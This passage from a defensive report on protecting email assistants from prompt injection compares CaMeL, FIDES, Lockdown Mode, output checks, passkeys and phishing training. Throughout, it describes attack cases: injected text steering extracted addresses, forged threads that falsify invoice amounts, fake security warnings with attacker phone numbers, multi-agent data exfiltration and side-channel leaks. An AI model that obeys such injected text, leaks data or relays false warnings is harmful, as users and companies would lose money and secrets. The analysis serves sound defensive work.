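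An employee can judge an email more easily than an unfamiliar command, so these rates may not apply to a mail assistant. Someone who approves dozens of ordinary replies a day could still develop the same habit. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans, and infers that they read plans more carefully than individual prompts. But users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Even so, a few requests at important points that clearly describe the consequences seem more likely to get the user's attention than many routine ones.

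### Separating private data from outside content

Developers can reduce the need for approvals by keeping outside content away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison proposed one such design, the Dual LLM pattern, in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools but never reads outside content, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's result under a name, and the privileged model can use that name to have the result displayed without reading it.

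Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that researchers at Google DeepMind found in this design. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, but if the notes contain injected text, it may return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the document there.

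### How CaMeL controls actions

The DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL (2025) to fix this flaw with information-flow control, which means labelling data by source and sensitivity and enforcing in ordinary code where each label may go. If the accounts employee asks the assistant to find a supplier's address in the latest email and send the supplier a payment schedule, CaMeL works in four steps:

1. **Plan.** The privileged model sees the employee's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the schedule.
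2. **Extract.** The quarantined model reads the email and returns something in the format of an email address.
3. **Label.** The interpreter, which is the software that runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it. The address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted.
4. **Check.** Before sending, the interpreter applies a security policy. If the address is on a trusted list, it sends the schedule. Otherwise, it can ask the employee or block the message.

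The first guarantee is that outside text can affect which branch of the planned program runs but cannot add a new action. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. The supplier's email cannot make the assistant search for login codes, because the program has no such step. The second guarantee covers the data passed to each tool, and it is only as good as the policies someone has written. Willison worries about leaving this work to users, since he finds security policies difficult even after two decades in the field.

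CaMeL also completes fewer tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites its reported results on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated agent tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the kinds of injection it was designed to stop succeeded. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%, and He and colleagues measured a loss of about 20% and about five times the tokens. These figures probably differ because the studies used different models and versions. He and colleagues attribute the loss to planning without seeing the data, which makes complex tasks harder.

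Some information can still leak through side channels, indirect signals such as timing or the number of requests. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that fetches a web page as many times as a secret number, so whoever runs the website can learn the number by counting the requests. A program that did this separately for each digit of the login code would need at most 54 requests. The attacker's email could not add such a loop to the plan, so this leak requires a program that already contains one.

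### How FIDES tracks labels

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, doesn't require a complete plan in advance. The agent decides on one step at a time, and ordinary code tracks the labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of people who may read it. A result that combines two sources, x and y, is untrusted if either source is untrusted. Only people who may read both sources may read the result:

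readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

In the accounts department, the sender and recipient of each email may read it. The table shows what the assistant could include in a reply to a stranger.

| Emails used for the reply | Who may read the result | May the stranger receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's | Employee and stranger | Yes |
| The stranger's and the supplier's | Employee | No |
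| The stranger's and the one with the login code | Employee | No |

The same rule can prevent accidental leaks. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an inbox in which Priya has sent Alex some sales figures and Marco has asked about them. If Alex's assistant uses both emails to write a reply, only Alex may read that reply, so the assistant cannot send it to Marco on its own. It could send the reply if Priya had copied Marco on her email.

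FIDES checks these labels before each tool call. One basic rule allows important actions only if untrusted data has not influenced them, and another lets information go only to people who may read it. For email, Costa and colleagues tested a more permissive combination, which lets a message reveal confidential information to a new reader if the decision to send it came from a trusted context. This lets the employee share a document without allowing a stranger's email to trigger the same disclosure.

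With these rules alone, reading one untrusted email would block many later actions, because everything the model wrote afterward would also be untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable, which the main model can pass to a tool without reading. The main model can also query a quarantined model about the text and accept only a restricted answer. A yes-or-no answer to "Does this email contain a meeting request?" carries at most one bit, which leaves little room for injected instructions.

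The guarantee covers direct copying of data, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent uses. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes this as a deliberate relaxation. According to Costa and colleagues, preventing such leaks too would essentially stop an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading confidential data.

### What FIDES costs in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with the attack ranked strongest against GPT-4o on the benchmark's public leaderboard. They counted 152 successful injections against an unprotected agent and none against any agent with policy checks. They also measured how many tasks each agent completed without an attack. The results below are for OpenAI's o1, a more capable reasoning model.

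| Tasks | Unprotected agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work, including email | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

The unprotected agent completed about 84% of tasks and FIDES about 61%, averaged across the four groups with equal weight. The paper also reports a 6.3% loss for FIDES with its policy checks switched off, but FIDES cannot guarantee security in that configuration. Some failures are intentional. Several banking tasks ask the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment because an outsider could have written the file.

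The perfect security result also depends on correct labels. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will appear.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have also tested systems of this kind mainly against fixed attacks. They ran a small adaptive test of Progent, another system that checks each tool call. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to defeat it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. However, the test covered only one type of adaptive attack on one small model, and the attack's milder wording may have made the model less likely to obey it. The agent's task completion under attack also fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

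### Deployments and successors in 2026

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in May as an experimental part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. By default, FIDES treats data from any unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label the tool that reads email, a stranger's message would count as trusted. Microsoft is considering stricter defaults.

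Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental support to GitHub's command-line assistant. According to Microsoft, GitHub's connector can label text from public projects as untrusted and text from private projects as private. A policy can then stop an agent that has read both from posting publicly, which would block the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated on the Pac-Man game. This support does not yet cover every tool.

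CaMeL has a successor for multi-agent systems. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a system could be insecure even if every agent used CaMeL. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants. A second agent fetches the records, which contain injected text. The coordinator treats the records as untrusted but includes the summary in its instructions to a third agent, which sends the messages. The third agent treats those instructions as trusted, so it also emails the applicants' data to an outside address.

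Their successor, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On the researchers' own benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The improvement over ordinary CaMeL is tiny on this benchmark, but the researchers' example shows that the original guarantee does not extend to the whole system. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, though the loss was small for the strongest models. The researchers ran the agents without any data policies, and a policy such as a fixed list of recipients could have stopped the email in their example.

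### Why control over tool calls does not make a summary true

Both designs leave a gap that matters greatly for text-only emails. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes attacks that affect only text, such as a document that produces a misleading summary. Costa and colleagues also exclude them. One attack in their tests made the agent recommend a particular travel destination, but they did not count it as a real injection because it changed no action and revealed no confidential data.

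Forcepoint's forged email thread shows how such an attack would get through CaMeL. The employee asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the email, gives it to the quarantined model and displays the result. The forged thread adds no step to this program, and the employee is allowed to read the email, so every check passes. The summary can still give the invoice amount as €46,200 instead of €8,650.

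The labels cannot correct this error because they record where the text came from, not whether it is true. The employee cannot tell from an "untrusted" label which amount is right, and a summary of a genuine email from a new supplier would have the same label.

A false security warning would pass the checks in the same way, and if the employee then phones the attacker, the interpreter has no tool call to block. The software can, however, refuse to display a link. Microsoft suggests treating a displayed link to an unapproved site as a public channel, so that the usual confidentiality rule applies.

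Information-flow control makes the false warning harder to personalise. A quarantined model that receives only the attacker's email cannot add a real supplier's name or the amount of a recent payment from elsewhere in the mailbox.

Costa and colleagues mention two possible remedies: showing the user that a passage is untrusted, or blocking it. Blocking would make an email assistant nearly useless, since most of what it summarises comes from other people. Tallam and Miller criticise CaMeL for not inspecting the final answer and propose checking it separately.

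Microsoft tells developers they can skip FIDES if an agent has no privileged tools and the worst outcome is "a wrong answer, not a wrong action". This is reasonable because FIDES would add little protection there, but a wrong answer given to an accounts department can still cost the company money.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Users who don't build their own assistants depend on the settings that vendors provide. Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's connections to the outside world. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists the following restrictions.

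| Feature | What changes in Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT can use only stored copies of pages |
| Images | ChatGPT cannot retrieve them from the web and may not show them in ordinary answers |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Users cannot give it network access |
| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT cannot download them, but users can upload them |
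| Apps on personal and small business accounts | ChatGPT blocks live access and changes that conflict with the protections |
| Apps in managed workspaces | The administrator chooses which apps and actions to allow |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | No change to network access |

These limits would have stopped the ShadowLeak attack, because it relied on Deep Research opening a live web address. Willison (2026) approves of the design because the restrictions don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could also deceive. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against determined data theft. OpenAI says most users do not need the mode.

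OpenAI advises administrators of managed workspaces against allowing an app to make changes that an attacker might be able to see. An app that can email any address seems to fit that description, so enabling it could reopen an outbound channel that Lockdown Mode is meant to close. On a personal account, the user can turn the mode off for a single chat, and an attacker could try to persuade them to do so through a false answer from the assistant.

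OpenAI acknowledges that Lockdown Mode does not guarantee against data leaks, and that injected text in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. If the accounts employee uploaded the attacker's email as a file, ChatGPT could still display a false security warning with a phone number to call.

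## Checking the displayed answer and protecting accounts

A false security warning in a summary can get past every limit on what an assistant may read or send, because the assistant is only showing text to its own user. The app can still check that text before displaying it. If the check misses the warning, the damage depends on what a deceived employee can give away.

### Phone numbers and urgent warnings

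Figueroa recommends scanning Gemini's output for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language, and flagging or suppressing any matches. A simple version for the accounts department might block any summary that contains both a phone number and a word such as "compromised" or "suspended".

This rule would catch the false password warning, but it would also block some genuine messages. For example, a supplier might write that it has suspended its payment portal after a security incident and ask customers to phone its accounts team instead. An accurate summary would contain the phone number and the urgent wording, so the employee would not see a number they need.

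Software can tell these two cases apart by comparing the summary with the visible text of the email. The numbers below are invented.

| | False security warning | Supplier's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Visible email | An ordinary note about an invoice, with no phone number | News of the suspended portal, with the number 020 7946 0018 |
| Summary | Says the employee's password is compromised and gives the number 020 7946 0991 | Says the portal is suspended and gives the number 020 7946 0018 |
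| Rule 1: block urgent wording with any phone number | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Rule 2: block a phone number that is missing from the visible email | Blocks it | Allows it |

The software has to recognise that +44 20 7946 0018 and 020 7946 0018 are the same number. It also has to compare the summary with the text the employee sees rather than with the HTML source, which contains the attacker's hidden number. An attacker can get past the comparison only by putting the number in the text the employee sees, where the mail filter can also detect it.

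If a summary fails the check, the app can withhold it and ask the employee to open the email, so a false alarm causes little inconvenience. The check has to finish before any of the answer appears, because an app that displays text while the model is still writing could show the number before removing it.

### Amounts and dates

Gibney advises developers to check a model's output against its source. This would have exposed the attack in Forcepoint's August test, because the false amount of €46,200 appeared in the summary but not in the visible email. The check would not have caught the forged thread that was in plain view, because that thread contained both €46,200 and the true amount of €8,650.

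The software could show both figures whenever an email contains more than one. But ordinary invoices list a net amount, tax and a total, so employees would see this note constantly and might stop reading it. Comparing the summary with the company's own records would be more useful. If the accounts system already holds an invoice for €8,650, the software should warn employees about a summary that gives €46,200, even if every word of the email is visible. This check depends on a record that the email's sender cannot change, and it cannot help with a supplier's first invoice.

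Searching for unsupported figures also misses omissions. The injected summaries in August left out the real deadline, but summaries made without an injection leave out details too, so a missing date is weak evidence of an attack.

### Known secrets

Software can also search for specific secrets, such as the login codes and account numbers in the employee's mailbox. Showing the employee their own login code is not yet a leak, so this check belongs where text leaves the company's control: in outgoing messages, web requests, links, image addresses and generated files.

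Searching for exact values produces few false alarms. If the mailbox holds 20 current six-digit codes, an unrelated six-digit invoice number has a 20 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 50,000, chance of matching one of them. A rule that blocked every six-digit number would catch codes missing from the list, but it would also block many invoice numbers.

An exact search misses a secret that the model has encoded or split across several answers, as well as any confidential fact that nobody put on the list. It also misses the false warning, which contains no secret.

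### Showing where each sentence came from

Figueroa suggests that providers visually separate AI-generated text from quoted material and let users see why a line appears. A label beside each sentence could give the sender and date of the email it came from. The false password warning would then appear with a stranger's name beside it. An employee who followed the label to the email would find no visible text supporting the warning.

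Ordinary code should write these labels, using its own record of which email it gave the model. If the model writes them, injected text can make it falsely name a trusted source. Labelling a summary of one email is straightforward for the code, but when the assistant combines several emails, the code may not be able to determine which one influenced a particular sentence.

Studies of chatbots suggest that few people will check a label if checking it takes effort. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). Citations raised trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random from other people's questions, although relevant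 ones raised it more.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) found similar behaviour among 12 students who used nine assistants. They asked the students to evaluate each answer's accuracy but did not mention the references. In every assistant, the students hovered over or clicked fewer than a quarter of the references. They engaged most with ChatGPT's, hovering over about 22% and clicking about 12%. The study is small, and a person can read a label without moving the mouse to it.

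In a much larger experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed 5,151 US adults a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw source labels, some saw one of several confidence indicators, and some saw neither. The indicators slightly changed how people judged the chatbot at first, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured opinions and did not test whether a label stopped anyone from acting on a false answer.

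None of these studies involved an attack or labels that pointed to a user's own email. They still give a reason for caution, because a label that nobody checks could make a false summary more convincing. In Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight users, participants preferred labels that showed an excerpt from the source, so they didn't have to open it. For an email assistant, that would mean printing the sender's address beside the sentence, where the employee sees it without clicking.

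### Keeping real alerts separate

Assistants also display genuine security notices, such as "A security risk was identified and blocked" in Google's Gemini. An attacker could make a model write a similar notice, and a user who has seen real ones might believe it.

The app can make its alerts harder to imitate by showing them in a fixed part of the screen that only ordinary code, not the model, can write to. Similarly, a web page cannot normally make the browser's address bar show another site's name. The app should also prevent the model from producing coloured boxes or warning icons that resemble real alerts.

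This helps only if employees know where real alerts appear. A company could teach them that real security alerts never appear in the assistant's summary and never ask anyone to read out a password or code. I expect this rule to work better than general advice to be careful, but nobody appears to have tested it with email summaries.

### Why a passkey cannot be read out

A company can also reduce the value of what the employee might disclose. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency, define phishing resistance as a login method's ability to keep secrets from an impostor without relying on the user's vigilance. A passkey provides this through a standard called WebAuthn:

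1. **Registration.** The employee's device creates two linked keys for the service's domain. The service stores the public key. The private key stays on the device or in an encrypted store that synchronises the employee's devices.
2. **Challenge.** At each login, the service sends a new random number.
3. **Domain check.** The browser tells the device which domain is asking, and the device looks for a key that belongs to it. It has no key for a lookalike site.
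4. **Unlocking.** The employee approves the login with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
5. **Signature.** The device uses the private key to sign the challenge, and the service checks the signature with the public key.

The employee never sees the private key, so they cannot read it to a caller. The signature is useless for another login because the next challenge will be different. The employee could disclose the PIN, but it only unlocks the key on their own device. An attacker might ask them to approve a login on the attacker's computer by scanning a QR code with their phone. NIST requires the phone and computer to be physically close for this kind of login, which makes this attack much harder to carry out remotely.

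### One-time codes and push approvals

Other common methods give the employee something to read out or approve.

| Login method | How a caller could exploit it | NIST's position |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The employee reads it out, and it works until they change it | Not phishing-resistant |
| One-time code by text message or from an app | The employee reads it out while it is valid | Not phishing-resistant |
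| Push notification with an "approve" button | The attacker starts a login and asks the employee to approve it | No longer acceptable, even if the user is meant to compare two numbers first |
| Push notification that requires a number from the login screen | The attacker reads the number to the employee, who types it | Not phishing-resistant |
| Passkey | The employee has nothing useful to disclose | Phishing-resistant |

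One-time codes protect well against guessing. NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts, which gives an attacker about a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code. The codes don't protect an account if the employee discloses one, because the service accepts a valid code no matter who types it.

NIST withdrew its approval of the compare-and-approve method because people approve requests without comparing the numbers. Attackers also send repeated requests until the user accepts one to stop the interruptions. Requiring the user to type the number prevents accidental approval, but the user may still type it if a caller tells them to.

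The guidelines also prohibit sending login codes by email, partly because an attacker may need only a password to open the mailbox. The rule also helps when an assistant reads the mailbox. If the accounts employee's services stopped emailing login codes, injected text could not make the assistant find one.

### What a passkey leaves exposed

A passkey protects only the login. The assistant works in a mailbox that the employee has already signed in to, so it can still leak the supplier's bank details through an image or a web request. If the service also accepts a password and a code, an attacker can ask the employee for those instead.

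Attackers can use the same method to exploit account recovery. For accounts that require two factors, NIST lets a service restore access after the user provides one recovery code and a single-factor login method, which can be a password. Services may email recovery codes, which can stay valid for up to 24 hours. An attacker who persuaded the employee to disclose the password, and obtained an emailed code by phone or through the assistant, could then recover the account. NIST requires the service to notify the user of every recovery, so the employee may discover the theft quickly.

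An attacker could also try to add their own device to the account. NIST warns that attackers may trick users into giving away the short-lived code that connects a new device. A company can reduce this risk by allowing new devices only after a passkey login.

Help desks are vulnerable because their staff can restore access for someone who sounds like an employee. Details from a mailbox, such as a manager's name or the amount of a recent invoice, can make an impostor more convincing, so a help desk should not accept them as proof of identity. It can instead call the employee on the number in the staff directory. NIST permits account recovery through a service's own staff if the service has analysed the risk and documented the method.

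Facts such as bank details have no equivalent of a passkey. The supplier has to give its account number to every customer who pays by transfer, and the number does not expire after ten minutes. If it leaks, the company cannot make it secret again.

### Calls and approvals for payment changes

Companies can make leaked facts less useful for fraud. If an email or a summary says that a supplier has new bank details, the employee should confirm the change by calling the number that was in the supplier's record in the accounts system before the message arrived. The employee should not take the number from the email or the assistant, because an assistant that searches the mailbox for it might return the attacker's number.

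This procedure works even if an attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox, because the phone call does not pass through it. It fails if the attacker has already changed the stored number, so a change of phone number needs the same check as a change of bank account. The employee can check the false password warning the same way, by calling the company's help desk on its usual number instead of the attacker's number.

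Barracuda also recommends human approval for payments and supplier changes, according to Mascellino. A second approver adds little if both people rely on the same false summary. The second person should open the original email, confirm that the first person made the phone call, and check which number they used. This takes time, so a company might require it only for new or changed payment details.

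A second approver can stop a payment to the wrong account but will not stop an employee from reading out a code over the phone.

### How much phishing training helps

Figueroa recommends teaching users that Gemini's summaries are not authoritative security alerts. No large study has measured the effect of teaching this, but several have measured the effect of ordinary phishing training, and the best evidence suggests that it is small.

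In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in which more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation received ten simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page, or an error page if they were in the control group. Trained employees failed the tests 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a relative reduction of 9.5%. How recently someone had completed the annual security course made no significant difference.

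The wording of the phishing email mattered far more than the training. Some emails fooled 1% or 2% of recipients and others about 30%. Over half of training sessions ended within ten seconds, and only 24% were completed. People who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fall for a later phishing email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

In the earlier estimate for accounts departments, a false warning in summaries would produce five calls. A 9.5% reduction in those calls would prevent about half a call. The trial measured clicks on links in emails, so its result may not apply to calls prompted by a summary.

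In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested 12,511 employees of a financial technology company and found that training had no significant effect on whether they clicked on phishing emails or reported them. Click rates rose from 7.0% for easily recognised emails to 15.0% for difficult ones. The untrained group had only 462 people, so its click rate has a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points. The study could therefore have missed an improvement as small as the one Ho and colleagues found.

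*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result from a year of tests on more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies. Among employees who failed a test, those who finished the extra training had, on average, a 70% lower risk of another unsafe action. However, people who complete training may differ from those who don't, and many people who click once would not click the next time even without training.

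*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), a study of 19,341 university employees, found that those who had clicked on one simulated phishing email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between employees, but clicking and then seeing a training page also raised the chance of clicking next time by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that encouraged reporting, or explained how phishing exploits emotions and mental shortcuts, largely removed this increase.

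Reporting may be the most useful habit to teach. In 36% to 55% of the groups that Rozema and Davis examined, someone reported the phishing email before anyone clicked on it, although training did not significantly improve this. One employee who reports a strange summary gives the security team a chance to remove the email behind it from other mailboxes.

### Each defence against each outbound channel

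In this table, "closes" assumes the defence works correctly everywhere the assistant's output appears, and "reduces" means a theft becomes less likely or less useful. The first channel covers phone calls, typed web addresses and replies that the user writes. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode has no row because it combines several of these limits.

| Defence | User tells the attacker | Assistant sends or posts its answer | Image or link preview loads | User opens a link or file | Assistant requests a web page | User copies invisible text | Eavesdropper watches traffic |
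|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail filters, input cleaning, markers, detectors and model training | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves open |
| Narrower access to data | Leaves open | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves open |
| No tools for sending, posting or opening live pages | Leaves open | Closes | Leaves open | Leaves open | Closes | Leaves open | Leaves open |
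| Approved recipients, or user approval before sending | Leaves open | Reduces | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| No outside images or link previews | Leaves open | Leaves open | Closes | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| No clickable links | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Reduces | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
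| Approved domains or exact addresses | Leaves open | Leaves open | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Information-flow control | Leaves open | Closes, except for side channels | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Removal of invisible characters from answers | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Closes | Leaves open |
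| Padding or grouping of network packets | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Reduces |
| Checks for contact details and warnings | Reduces | Leaves open | Leaves open | Reduces | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Search for known secrets | Leaves open | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves open |
| Source labels and a separate alert area | Reduces | Leaves open | Leaves open | Reduces | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
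| Passkeys in place of passwords and codes | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves open |
| Calls to a number already held | Reduces | Leaves open | Leaves open | Reduces | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Second approver for changed payment details | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Phishing training | Reduces slightly | Leaves open | Leaves open | Reduces slightly | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
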